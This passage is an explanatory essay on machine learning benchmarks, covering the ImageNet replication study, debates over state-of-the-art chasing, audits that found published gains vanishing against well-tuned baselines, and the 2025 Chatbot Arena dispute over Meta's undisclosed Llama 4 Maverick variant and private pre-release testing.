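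Recht and colleagues split the difference between the old error $L_S$ and the new error $L_{S'}$ into three parts:

$$L_S - L_{S'} = (L_S - L_D) + (L_D - L_{D'}) + (L_{D'} - L_{S'})$$

Here $L_D$ is the model's expected error under the original collection process, and $L_{D'}$ is its expected error under the new one. The first bracket is adaptive overfitting, the second is the effect of any systematic difference between the two processes, and the third is random sampling error in the new test. With 10,000 photographs, sampling error is about one percentage point at most. So either researchers had overfitted the old test or the new photographs were harder.

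The way to tell is to compare old models with recent ones. Recent models came after many more rounds of tuning on the same test, so if overfitting were the cause they should lose the most on new photographs. They lost slightly less. Recht and colleagues fitted a line to the results,

$$\text{acc}_{\text{new}} = 1.11 \cdot \text{acc}_{\text{orig}} - 20.2\%$$

and a slope above 1 means that a model one point ahead on the old test was on average 1.1 points ahead on the new one. On CIFAR-10, a smaller image benchmark that they also rebuilt, the slope was 1.7. A decade of chasing a few tenths of a point had apparently produced real improvements.

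The most likely remaining explanation is that the new photographs are harder. To see how much the choice of photographs mattered, the researchers built three versions of the new test from the same pool, according to how many workers agreed that a photograph showed the named object. Models scored 2 points higher than on the original test on the version with the most agreement, and 12 points lower on the version with the least, although the labels were correct in all three. This 14-point difference is as large as the whole range of scores among the convolutional networks published after AlexNet. But agreement among workers can't be the full explanation, because it was slightly higher for the hardest version (73%) than for the original photographs (71%). Recht and colleagues say they do not know which properties of the new images caused the drop.

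They also leave open the possibility that overfitting from repeated use of the test set inflated every model's score by the same amount, which would not change the slope. Ruling this out would take a test set drawn at the start and kept unused, and they knew of none for either benchmark.

The result casts doubt on claims of "superhuman" image recognition. ResNet beat the 5% human error figure in 2015, but the best model of 2018 had an error of about 10% on the new photographs. Nobody had measured human error on those photographs, but a small experiment on CIFAR-10 suggested that the images models did worst on were no harder for humans.

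### Rankings without scores

There are two suggested explanations for why so much reuse of the test set did so little damage. The first comes from the Ladder, an algorithm Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt designed for running contests. It reports a new score only when an entry clearly beats the previous best, so contestants learn too little about the test set to overfit to it. Blum and Hardt remarked that researchers may unintentionally do something similar, since they mostly ignore results that don't beat the state of the art. If so, the much-criticised obsession with the top score partly protects the test set. The second explanation is that the models are too similar for reuse to inflate some scores much more than others. Recht and colleagues found little evidence to choose between the two.

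*Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* (2025) summarises a general defence of benchmarks that Hardt has since built on results like these. The defence is that rankings tend to hold when the test set changes, even though the accuracy figures themselves are close to meaningless, so a benchmark can still serve its main purpose of identifying the better method.

A simple model that Recht and colleagues offer as an illustration helps explain how this could happen. Suppose each photograph has a difficulty, and difficulties follow a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. Each system $j$ has a single skill level $s_j$. With suitable assumptions its accuracy is

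$$\Phi\left(\frac{s_j - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + 1}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ converts a position on the bell curve into a probability. A harder test has a larger $\mu$, which lowers everybody's accuracy and cannot reorder anyone. It can even widen the gaps. For a shift of about the size seen on ImageNet, systems at 76% and 78% would drop to roughly 64.3% and 66.7%. The authors warn against treating this as the true explanation, and it clearly assumes a lot. In particular it assumes that skill is one number. That is fairly reasonable for networks that all learned to name objects from the same million photographs.

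Hardt's argument has the same limit. Rankings are stable only when the models have trained on the same data. That was true of nearly all ImageNet models, but the developers of today's language models each assemble their own data. *Position: Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research* (2026) also cites evidence that the winning method often depends on the choice of test set. A ranking on ImageNet therefore may not hold on a different task. This is consistent with the results of Recht and colleagues, who copied one test as closely as they could.

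The way a question is put can also affect how models rank. When Desai and colleagues compared some of their rankings with an earlier evaluation of the same models, the two agreed well on ten benchmarks (an average rank correlation of 0.74) and poorly on four (0.25). This was probably because those four required free-form answers, which the prompts led models to format differently. Only three models appeared in both sets, so these correlations are very rough.

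A researcher choosing between two methods needs only a reliable ranking. That isn't enough for a hospital that needs to know whether a system is right 83% or 72% of the time, or for a company deciding whether a model misbehaves rarely enough to release.

### Did benchmarks narrow the field?

Koch and Peterson start from the same contest but take a less favourable view of its effects. They call the field a "monoculture", a term from farming, where planting a single crop gives large harvests but reduces variety. They attribute the monoculture partly to researchers making small changes to the current best system because it is a safe career move. After 2012 the best system used deep learning, meaning neural networks with many layers, so researchers made small changes to neural networks.

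Their main evidence is a count of publications on different techniques from 1993 to 2018. The number of papers on deep learning rose sharply in 2013. The number on rival techniques, such as support vector machines and Bayesian networks, stayed roughly level, so their share of a fast-growing field shrank. ImageNet entries converged on deep learning in the same way, on a smaller scale.

Hardware, data and funding also changed in those years. The arithmetic of neural networks breaks up into many small calculations that a graphics chip can do at once, and Nvidia had released software in 2006 that let programmers use its chips for such work. ImageNet supplied far more labelled pictures than anyone had had before. Koch and Peterson say that other kinds of model could not exploit the chips or the data to the same extent. Within months of the win by Hinton and his students, Google bought their company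 for $44 million, and Facebook hired LeCun in 2013. By 2022 the US government was spending more than $6 billion a year on AI research, while Google, Microsoft and Meta were spending at least $20 billion. A scientist at Apple told Koch and Peterson that adding data and computation was the path of least resistance, because some improvement in the score was guaranteed. That guarantee would give a company reason to make the cautious choice even if it never published a paper.

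Researchers had been competing for benchmark scores since the late 1980s, and for about 25 years several families of methods had similar accuracy and were popular at different times. So the SOTA norm can't have produced the monoculture by itself. Around 2012, one family's scores began to rise reliably with more chips and data, and the norm probably then made researchers switch to it faster and more completely than they would have otherwise. This is largely compatible with Koch and Peterson's account, in which conservatism is only part of the cause.

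The norm of ranking methods by benchmark score reduced the credit given to methods that learn from little data. Early machine learning papers often included a learning curve, a plot of accuracy against the number of training examples, which made this strength visible. Tables of final accuracy largely replaced these plots. A method that came second with a hundredth of the data would have looked good on a learning curve, but the table shows only its lower accuracy.

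It's less clear that the narrowing was a mistake. If one method works much better than the rest, people ought to move to it, and a count of papers cannot show which discoveries the abandoned methods would have led to. There was also plenty of invention within the one family, at least until 2017. GoogLeNet and ResNet, which won in 2014 and 2015, introduced designs that *Academic competitions* ranks as important contributions to deep learning.

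The history of AlexNet is probably the best argument for Koch and Peterson's view. Hinton had worked on neural networks through decades when most of the field thought they were a dead end. Li spent more than two years and much of her research budget on a dataset that raised nobody's score. Both took career risks that the ImageNet contest later rewarded well, but a researcher who followed the contest's incentives would not have taken them.

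### The alchemy dispute

In 2017 NeurIPS, the main machine learning conference, gave its "test of time" award to Ali Rahimi and Ben Recht for their 2007 work on random features, a fast way to approximate a kind of support vector machine. According to Koch and Peterson, Rahimi and Recht complained in their acceptance speech that deep learning had become "alchemy", because researchers could get deep networks to work through trial and error but could not say why they worked. In 2007, they said, the conference's "rigor police" had kept them from claiming more than they could prove about their algorithm.

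LeCun was furious. He did not claim that anyone understood the networks, but he objected to treating that as a reason to hold back. He compared holding back to searching for lost keys under a street light when you know you dropped them elsewhere. His history makes his anger understandable. If reviewers really had rejected his work for offering no insight, demands for understanding had delayed a method that turned out to be right.

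Each side had a point, partly because they were talking about different things. LeCun was defending a way to choose methods, and the ImageNet record supports him. Rahimi and Recht were worried about how well people understand the methods they choose, and high scores don't help much with that. Koch and Peterson report that leading researchers now widely accept the criticism. Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer (the design behind current language models), ended a 2020 paper by attributing the success of his designs to "divine benevolence".

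Recht later supplied evidence for both sides. He and his colleagues rebuilt the image tests, and on CIFAR-10 they included random features among the older methods. Random features ranked 31st on both the original test and the new one, but lost 12.5 points of accuracy where the best deep network lost 2.9. So the method with better theory behind it lost more accuracy on new photographs, as LeCun might have predicted. But nobody had predicted that the best models would lose more than ten points on a careful copy of ImageNet, and after all their experiments Recht and his colleagues still couldn't say what made the new photographs harder for the networks to classify.

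## Published gains that vanished against a well-tuned baseline

In the ImageNet contest, each team tuned its own system, so every entry was tuned by people who wanted it to win. In an ordinary machine learning paper, researchers tune their new method, then either run the older methods themselves or copy the scores from someone else's table. They have good reasons to get the most out of the new method and hardly any to do the same for the baseline. Between 2017 and 2020, several groups carefully tuned the baselines, and much of the published progress in the fields they examined disappeared.

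### The recommender systems audit

A recommender system suggests films, articles or products to people based on their own and others' past choices. In top-n recommendation, a standard version of the problem, researchers hide some of each user's choices, have the system produce a ranked list of, say, ten items, and count how many of the hidden choices appear in it. By the late 2010s deep learning dominated this research, and papers claimed substantial progress.

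To test the claim, Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019), in *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, searched the 2015 to 2018 proceedings of four leading conferences by hand. They selected every long paper that proposed a deep learning method for top-n recommendation and evaluated it with the usual kinds of metric, 18 papers in all. They looked for each paper's code and data, asked the authors for anything missing, and gave them 30 days to reply. They counted a paper as reproducible if its code ran with at most minimal changes and at least one of its datasets was available, along with the split into training and test data or enough detail to rebuild it.

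Seven of the 18 papers met these conditions, including one of the seven from RecSys, the conference devoted to recommender systems. The criteria were fairly strict, and the 11 papers that failed them may well contain sound results, but outsiders have no practical way to check.

The auditors ran the seven surviving methods against a set of simple ones. The simplest recommends the most popular items to everybody. Another finds items similar to those a person has already chosen, scoring the similarity of items $i$ and $j$ as

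$$s_{ij} = \frac{n_{ij}}{\sqrt{n_i n_j} + h}$$

where $n_{ij}$ counts the people who chose both items, and $n_i$ and $n_j$ count those who chose each one. The score is high when much the same people chose both items, and the number $h$ lowers it for items that few people chose. Such a method has only a handful of settings, and the auditors tried 35 combinations for each baseline on each dataset. They mostly ran the neural methods with the settings that the original papers reported as best. That was reasonable, since the data, code and procedure were the same, but it leaves a small asymmetry, because only the baselines got a fresh search.

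Here is one comparison for each method, in per cent. Higher is better throughout.

| Neural method | Test | Neural method's score | Best simple method's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMN | Pinterest, hit rate in top 5 | 68.7 | 70.2 |
| MCRec | MovieLens 100K, precision in top 10 | 30.8 | 33.3 |
| CVAE | CiteULike-a, recall in top 50 | 7.7 | 18.4 |
| CDL | CiteULike-a, recall in top 50 | 5.4 | 21.4 |
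| NeuMF | Pinterest, hit rate in top 5 | 70.2 | 71.1 |
| SpectralCF | MovieLens 1M, recall in top 20 | 18.4 | 29.1 |
| Mult-VAE | Netflix, recall in top 20 | 26.3 | 22.0 |

Some of the neural methods did better elsewhere. NeuMF clearly beat the simple methods on a large set of film ratings, and CVAE and CDL beat them on some datasets when the lists had 100 items or more, which is longer than most people would read. Six of the seven neural methods therefore failed to beat simple, tuned methods consistently, but they did not always lose. Mult-VAE, the seventh, beat the simple methods everywhere by 10 to 20%, but its lead over SLIM, a linear method from 2011, was at most 5% and vanished at some list lengths.

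CDL and CVAE show how a field can report steady progress while its new methods still do worse than simple ones. CVAE (2018) beat CDL (2015), one of its baselines, in every comparison, so the CVAE paper could truthfully report an advance. But in lists of 50 recommendations, both found fewer than half as many of the hidden articles as a simple method that compared the articles' content. NeuMF became a standard baseline for newer neural methods, even though simple methods beat it on one of its two datasets and SLIM beat it on the other.

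SpectralCF beat the best baseline by about 50% on the film data released with its paper, which was already split into training and test sets. On the other two datasets, it did worse than simply recommending the most popular items. The auditors found that popular films dominated the published test set far more than they would in a random split. When they made their own random splits, as the paper described, SpectralCF did only about as well as recommending the most popular films. They wrote to its authors about the discrepancy and got no explanation.

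Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues call this "phantom progress" and blame mainly the choice and tuning of baselines. They also counted more than 20 public datasets across the 18 papers, most of which appeared in only one or two. In DARPA's contests, a claim to the state of the art was meaningful because everyone faced the same data and an independent body chose the test. Authors in this field still made the claim, but they picked their own datasets, metrics, recommendation list lengths and baselines. That freedom seems more to blame than benchmarks themselves.

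A longer follow-up by Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues, *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (2019), covered 12 reproducible methods and found that simple methods could outperform 11 of them. None of the computationally complex neural methods was consistently better than older learning techniques such as linear models.

### Language models and image search

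The problem was not peculiar to recommender systems. Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017), in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, compared three designs for networks that predict the next word of a text. The LSTM dates from 1997. The recurrent highway network (RHN) was a recent human design, and a third, which they call NAS, came out of an automated search through thousands of candidates. The metric was perplexity, familiar from the speech grammars, and a lower value means that the model hesitates between fewer words. The researchers gave every design the same limit on size and the same automatic tuner. On the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text, the LSTM went from last place to first:

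| Design | Best earlier published perplexity | After equal tuning |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 |
| RHN | 65.4 | 62.2 |
| NAS | 62.4 | 59.7 |

All three designs improved with tuning, but the oldest, the LSTM, improved most, probably because the inventors of the newer designs had already tuned their own work. Melis and colleagues could not rule out that their set-up favoured LSTMs, but this is less of a concern because another group, working at the same time, got an LSTM's perplexity down to 57.3. The LSTM won by a wider margin on a second collection of text, and the designs nearly tied on a third. The safest conclusion is that they were about equally good and that the published ranking mostly reflected differences in tuning.

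In *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020) examined metric learning, which trains networks to place similar pictures close together and different ones far apart, for uses such as image search and face recognition. Much of the research in this field seeks better loss functions, the formulas that measure a network's error during training. The oldest in their study, the contrastive loss, dates from 2006, and many papers reported more than double its accuracy.

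Some of the low figures for the old methods seemed to come from a single 2016 paper, whose version of the contrastive loss used only a tiny fraction of the available pairs of pictures. The same paper ran the triplet loss, another old method, with a key setting at 1, when about 0.1 works best. Most later authors cited these figures without running the old methods again. Some also changed the underlying network along with the loss. One widely cited 2017 paper used a network that found the right match for 48.7% of pictures in a set of bird photographs before any metric learning, compared with 41.1% for its rivals' network. Most papers also tuned on the test set and reported each method's best test score during training.

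Musgrave and colleagues tuned 14 methods in the same way, without using the test data, and ran each one ten times. The 2006 loss came first on the bird images, with 68.1%. The best newer method beat it by 85.5% to 81.8% on images of cars and by 76.2% to 73.1% on images of products. The abstract calls the improvements "marginal at best", which slightly understates gains of three or four points when the uncertainty is about half a point, though these gains are far short of a doubling. Testing every method under the same conditions can also put some at a disadvantage. One method that did badly with small batches of images caught up with the rest when the researchers trained it on large ones.

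Complaints like these are older than deep learning. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues cite a 2009 analysis of search engine research, which concluded that years of reported improvements "don't add up". The share of all published gains that would disappear is unknown, because nobody has chosen fields to audit at random and researchers probably audit the ones they already distrust. The ImageNet gains held up when models were tested on a new set of photographs.

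### Twenty runs against one

Nobody has to cheat for this to happen. Suppose two methods are equally good, and the score of either varies from run to run with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 0.5 points. The researchers run their new method 20 times as they develop it and report the best run, and they run the baseline once. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of $k$ independent runs beats the average run by an expected

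$$\sigma \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z \; k\,\phi(z)\,\Phi(z)^{k-1}\, dz$$

Here $\phi(z)$ is the height of the standard bell curve at $z$ and $\Phi(z)$ is the share of its area to the left of $z$. The middle part of the formula is the chance that the best run lands at $z$, meaning that one of the $k$ runs lands there and the other $k-1$ fall below it. For 20 runs the integral is 1.87, so the expected lead is 0.93 points.

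| Runs of the new method | Expected lead over one baseline run (points) | Chance that the new method comes out ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 5 | 0.58 | 83% |
| 20 | 0.93 | 95% |
| 100 | 1.25 | 99% |

The last column can be calculated without an integral. Of the 21 equally good runs, 20 belong to the new method and one to the baseline. Each run has the same chance of being the best, so the new method wins 20 times out of 21. A company that privately tests many variants of a chatbot and publishes the best score benefits for the same reason.

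Luck of this kind can explain a gain of a point or so, but not the LSTM's improvement from 69.0 to 58.3. When Melis and colleagues retrained their best models with fresh random seeds, the results were about one standard deviation worse, or roughly 0.4 points on that dataset. The rest of the improvement was real and came from better settings. If a method's score has a standard deviation of 2 points across reasonable settings, the best of 20 choices will score about 3.7 points above the average choice. A rerun will reproduce most of that gain, so repeating the experiment does not expose the problem. The gain still shows nothing about the new method if the baseline would have gained as much from the same search.

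Spending the same effort on tuning both methods fixes this. If two equally good methods get 20 tries each, the expected difference between their best scores is zero, however noisy the scores are. If the new method gets 20 tries and the baseline gets 5, the new method's expected lead is 0.35 points in the example above.

### What reviewers ask for

Papers are expected to beat the state of the art mostly out of custom. In recommender systems, according to Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues, reviewers and authors often think it is enough to outperform some set of existing algorithms on one or two public datasets, by one or two established metrics. Authors who do this against a weak baseline get the same credit as authors who do so against a strong one, and authors who tune the baseline well may have nothing to publish.

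For *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2021), Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues read the main sections of the 100 most cited papers from the conferences NeurIPS and ICML in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019, sentence by sentence, and noted every quality that the authors presented as desirable in their own work. Performance came up in 96% of the papers, generalization in 89%, quantitative evidence in 85% and novelty in 77%. But 68% mentioned no societal need for the work, and 98% mentioned no possible negative effect.

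The annotators agreed only moderately on which values a given paper contained, but agreed much more on which were most common overall. More important, all of these papers were successes, and a paper can emphasize performance without holding a record. The study therefore shows what successful authors thought was worth saying, but not what got their papers accepted. *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025) still lists the link between stated values and citations or funding as future work.

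Official guidance is looser than the custom of expecting a top score. The review form of AISTATS, a conference on AI and statistics, covers soundness, significance and novelty. NeurIPS lets authors declare their type of contribution, and one option is understanding a negative result, although the guidance sets a high bar for significance and originality. NeurIPS's *2026 Competition Track Reviewing Guidelines* (2026) call for contests that yield insight and lasting resources, "not just a leaderboard". None of these criteria is the same as a top score, but a hurried reviewer can easily read "significance" as the size of the gain.

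There is little evidence on what reviewers actually do. Koch and Peterson's claim that a SOTA result became necessary for the main conferences rests on their interviews and historical account. One well-documented case is at least partial evidence against it. *Position: There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See* (2026), a position paper by Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues, describes the reception of the 2014 paper that introduced generative adversarial networks, in which one network makes pictures and another tries to tell them from real ones. The 2014 paper stated that it did not claim to beat existing methods. One reviewer thought it perhaps not quite strong enough for the conference, but the conference accepted it, and it became one of the most cited papers in machine learning. Lotfi and colleagues reasonably use the case to show how poorly the usual criteria measured a new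 framework, but it also shows that a paper could be accepted without a SOTA result.

They also say that reviewers under time pressure give too much weight to signals that are easy to check, such as benchmark performance. This is plausible, but the works they cite for it are about biomedical research and research funding. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) argues that SOTA-chasing has no scientific, engineering or societal justification and persists because of reputational and financial rewards. The role of rewards is easy to believe, but the claim that SOTA-chasing has no justification is hard to reconcile with 2012, when a score on a shared test overturned a prejudice against neural networks.

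### What might replace the best score

Herel and Mikolov (2023), in *Advancing State of the Art in Language Modeling*, propose a small change. Researchers would publish the probabilities that their model gave to each word of the test text, so that anyone could average them with another model's and see whether the combination improves. Suppose model A gives the right word a probability of 0.4 in one place and 0.1 in another, and model B gives 0.05 and 0.4. A has a perplexity of 5 and B a worse one of 7.1, but averaging their probabilities brings it down to 4.2. B would rank below A on a leaderboard even though it has learned something that A has not. However, averaging two runs of the same method usually helps too, so a fair test would still need a proper baseline, which here is the improvement from adding a second run of A's method.

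*Position: Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research*, by Jairo Diaz-Rodriguez, proposes a different standard for what counts as a result. An author would state an idea about how models work, derive a "signature" (a pattern that real models should show if the idea is right), and design an experiment to look for it. In the paper's invented example, the idea is that language models stick more closely to a prompt's topic as the prompt gets longer, and the signature is a rising similarity between prompt and answer. The experiment uses 200 documents and prompts of up to 200 tokens (words or pieces of words), and includes an older kind of network for which the idea predicts no such rise. Diaz-Rodriguez asks reviewers not to reject such a paper mainly because it sets no record, or to demand larger models when the claim does not concern them. Small groups could then do publishable work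 without a large laboratory's budget.

Diaz-Rodriguez also presents the case for benchmarks. They help a large field coordinate, and benchmark gains are harder to manipulate and easier to judge consistently than tailored experiments, which researchers can unconsciously tune until the results support the story they like. He answers that tailored tests can be just as rigorous if they use explicit predictions and controls.

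The audits support both sides of this exchange. They show that authors who also run the competing methods can easily inflate a benchmark gain without meaning to. But in metric learning, new losses came with theoretical explanations of why they should work better, and, as Musgrave and colleagues point out, an explanation of a gain must be wrong if there was no gain. A careful comparison with a 2006 method exposed the missing gains, and an experiment that looked only for the predicted pattern might not have. This is the strongest defence of required comparisons, and it supports asking for better ones.

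But better comparisons cost money. Melis and colleagues needed thousands of training runs, on small datasets, and they warn that the same care in machine translation would be much more expensive. A conference that required such thorough tuning from everyone would shut out many of the small groups that Diaz-Rodriguez wants to let in. Equal tuning takes fewer runs than exhaustive tuning, since a group that can run only five tries per method can give every method five and report that it did. It could also share its code for tuning the baselines, which Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues found authors often left out.

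Lotfi and colleagues would keep benchmarks but stop using them as the only standard. They want to protect ideas that look uncompetitive now but later turn out to matter for a purpose nobody had in mind. For example, the mathematics of backpropagation, the standard way of training neural networks, first appeared in a 1970 master's thesis on rounding errors. A conference might run several scoring systems in parallel, one rewarding novelty and another performance, and take the top papers from each. It might also choose partly by lottery among papers of nearly equal merit, or offer protected venues for a limited time. One objection is that nobody can observe the discoveries that benchmarks prevented, so the loss can't be tested. Lotfi and colleagues concede this and compare the situation to conservation, where people protect species without knowing which will prove essential. The analogy justifies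 some diversity but doesn't show how much to give up for it.

Lotfi and colleagues also apply their argument to safety. Whether a photograph shows a particular bird does not depend on who is judging, and decades of use have given researchers some confidence that higher scores on such tests mean better systems. But judgements about whether a model is aligned or safe depend on standards that people have to work out among themselves, and nobody has yet shown that scores on refusal or bias track those standards. Lotfi and colleagues want metrics for these properties, but do not want people to use them to decide which research survives before anyone has validated them. The audits make this worry more pressing, because a mistaken picture of progress in recommender systems lasted for years even though the right answers were in the data. Auditors eventually corrected it by tuning an old method and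 scoring it again, which only works when people agree on what the score should measure.

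## Chatbot Arena and Llama 4 in 2025

In those papers, researchers competed for publication and usually ran their rivals' methods themselves. From 2023 the main competitors in Chatbot Arena, the most closely watched ranking in AI, were companies. They entered their own products, the public judged them, and a high place was good advertising. A large company could also make many more attempts than a university group.

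### Two anonymous answers and a vote

Researchers at Berkeley, Stanford and other universities launched Chatbot Arena in May 2023 under the name LMSYS. It later became LMArena and is now called Arena. In each "battle", a visitor types a question or request, two language models answer anonymously, and the visitor votes for the better answer or declares a tie. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), an audit of the site by researchers at the AI company Cohere and several universities, puts the total at more than three million votes. Singh and colleagues think the site became popular because multiple-choice tests no longer resembled what people did with chatbots. Visitors also bring new prompts every day, so in principle nobody can learn the test in advance.

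Ranking models by the share of battles they win would flatter any model that mostly met weak opponents. The Arena therefore uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that gives every model a rating $R$ and assumes that

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

Two models with equal ratings each win half the time. A 100-point lead means winning 64% of battles, and a 200-point lead means winning 76%.

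Suppose a new model wins 560 of 1,000 battles against an opponent rated 1,200 and 450 of 1,000 against an opponent rated 1,300. The first result alone implies a rating of 1,242, and the second implies 1,265. The software picks the rating that makes both results together most likely, which is the one where the expected number of wins equals the actual 1,010. That rating is about 1,254, at which the formula predicts 576 wins against the first opponent and 434 against the second. In practice the software estimates all the ratings at once, so it can compare two models that have never been matched against each other, as long as a chain of common opponents connects them.

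The standard error of a rating is roughly $347/\sqrt{n}$ points after $n$ votes between well-matched models. Our new model has 2,000 votes, so its margin is about 15 points either way. Models whose ranges overlap can share a place in the Arena's ranking.

Each vote records which of two answers a visitor preferred in a fairly short chat, since the site limits prompts to 12,000 characters. Nobody checks whether the preferred answer was correct. The visitors also aren't representative of the public. Singh and colleagues note that they lean towards software developers, and that a published sample of 33,000 conversations contained dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none that mentioned Chaucer.

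Companies and journalists treated the Chatbot Arena leaderboard as a ranking of the most capable AI systems, and some researchers used its ratings as a measure of alignment. The leader could change within days. A Google model took first place on 14 November 2024, an OpenAI model on 20 November, and another Google model on 21 November. Singh and colleagues doubt that any company could develop two leading models in a week, and suspect that Google was testing several versions at the same time.

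### Two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

In early April 2025 Meta released Llama 4, a family of models that anyone could download. One of them, Maverick, appeared in second place on the Arena, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, under the name "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental". According to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, many users assumed this was the model Meta had released, then noticed that the public version lacked the expressive, emoji-filled answers that had won the battles.

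The Arena responded on 8 April in a statement quoted by Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models. The Arena wrote that "Meta's interpretation of our policy did not match what we expect from model providers" and that Meta should have made clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". It also published more than 2,000 of the battles. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) describes the experimental model's answers as consistently longer and more heavily formatted.

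The Arena then added the downloadable version. TechEDT's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* quotes an 11 April post on X that put it in 32nd place. The exact rank depends on that post, but AiNews also reports that the released model ranked below several older ones, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Meta did not deny that the versions differed. It told reporters that it often tried several variants and that this one was "optimized for conversationality". In Meta's defence, the model's name included the word "experimental", and heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the rules did not specifically forbid customized versions. But Meta had not disclosed that the score belonged to a model the public could not download.

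The experimental model's second place was probably accurate, because visitors did prefer its answers. But the shared name misled people into crediting the released model with the experimental one's popularity. The gap between second and 32nd also shows how far a company could raise a model's rank by adapting it to voters' taste.

### Private tests before release

Three weeks later Singh and colleagues published their audit. It covered 243 models from 42 providers and drew on about two million battles, mostly from data that the Arena had released. The Cohere researchers who worked on it were not neutral. Their company competes on the Arena, and they disclose that they began the work after one of their own models seemed to appear in too few battles. Much of their evidence, though, can be checked.

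The Arena removed battles with unreleased models from its published data, so the researchers collected their own sample. Between January and March 2025, a program visited the site about 150 times a day and collected 5,864 battles, asking the anonymous models who they were and who had trained them. The Arena discards votes from battles in which a model reveals its identity, so the visits should not have affected the ratings. Many of the models appeared under code names. Two of these, "goose" and "gaia", replied that they were Llama, trained by Meta. The researchers counted 27 private models from Meta, 10 from Google and 7 from Amazon on the main leaderboard, and 16 more from Meta on the separate leaderboard for images. They found none from academic laboratories.

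These counts are approximate because a model can be wrong about who made it, and 14 more private models could not be traced to anyone. The sample also covered the months just before Llama 4, when Meta had more reason than usual to test. But the Arena did not dispute the basic fact, and in *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, a press report, it says that it helped Meta with testing before the release, as it had helped many other providers.

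### How much the best variant gains

A company that tests many variants and publishes only the best score gains the same advantage as a researcher who runs a new method 20 times and reports only the best result. The first version of the audit estimated this advantage at more than 100 points. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objected that the estimate came from a simulation with an arbitrarily chosen spread of scores. By LMArena's own analysis, the gain is about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, and it disappears as new votes arrive.

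Singh and colleagues revised the paper in May 2025. Its main text now gives a gain of about 50 points for 20 variants, although a summary box still has 100 points for 10. More usefully, an appendix separates two cases. If all the variants are equally good, only luck distinguishes them. Each rating has a standard error of 6.3 points after 3,000 votes, so by the same calculation as for repeated runs, the best of 50 variants gains about 14 points, which isn't far from LMArena's 11. (Singh and colleagues use a rougher formula that gives 18.)

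The other case is more realistic, since companies test variants that differ in their training. Suppose the variants' true ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points. The total spread is then $\sqrt{20^2 + 6.3^2}$, or about 21 points, and the best of 50 will score about 47 points above the average variant. About 4 of these points are luck. The other 43 are a real advantage with Arena voters and would remain if more votes were collected.

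So LMArena was right that the part of the advantage due to luck disappears, and Singh and colleagues were right that most of the advantage might remain. LMArena also argues that a good benchmark should help companies find their best model. This would fully answer the criticism if the best model on the Arena were the best model in general, but Maverick is one reason to doubt that. The Arena had first replied that it publishes a score only for the model a company releases. In a post on the dispute, Willison wrote that this reply disappointed him because it did not address the cherry-picking.

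The 20-point figure is an assumption, and there is little direct evidence for it. Cohere submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. LMArena replied, correctly, that the confidence intervals overlapped, because the gap is little more than one standard error. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,097 and 1,059. That gap is a little over two standard errors, so it is probably real, but this is only one pair of models.

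### Unequal shares of battles and data

Battles also give companies data, because the Arena sends visitors' prompts to the companies' servers. By the audit's estimate, OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, had together received 29.7%. On some days a single model from Google or OpenAI appeared in about 34% of the battles in the researchers' sample, whereas no model from Reka, a small company, ever exceeded 3.3%. These daily rates are rough, and OpenAI's highest is based on a sample of only 100 battles, 34 of which included its model.

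LMArena put the share of open models at 40.9% and said the audit undercounted them by leaving out families such as Llama. Most of this disagreement is about definitions. The audit counts 41 fully open-source models as a separate group with 8.9% of the data, and including them brings its total for open models to 38.6%. LMArena also said it shows the best models more often, whoever makes them, to give visitors a better experience. That's reasonable for a website, but it gives more data to the companies that are already ahead.

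*The Leaderboard Illusion* also reports that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing in battles, although the Arena officially listed only 47 as retired. This affected 80% of proprietary models and nearly 90% of open ones, a modest difference. A retired model's rating can still mislead because the prompts change. The share of non-English prompts rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025, and the rating of a model that left early doesn't reflect that change.

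To measure how much training on Arena data helps, Singh and colleagues further trained three versions of a Cohere model, using the same number of training steps but different amounts of Arena data. They tested each version on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult Arena prompts, with GPT-4o choosing between its answer and one from a small Llama model. They also tested the versions on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge.

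| Arena data in the training mix | Battles won on ArenaHard (%) | MMLU score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5 | 66.5 |
| 30% | 42.7 | 64.4 |
| 70% | 49.9 | 65.9 |

The audit's much-quoted "112%" is the relative increase from 23.5 to 49.9. LMArena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed set of prompts with an AI judge and no human votes, so the experiment shows nothing about the Arena itself. Singh and colleagues point out that ArenaHard scores have a 98.6% correlation with Arena rankings. This is fairly good evidence that ArenaHard tracks the Arena, but the correlation may be weaker for models trained on Arena prompts, because such training is the usual way a benchmark stops tracking what it is meant to measure (Goodhart's law).

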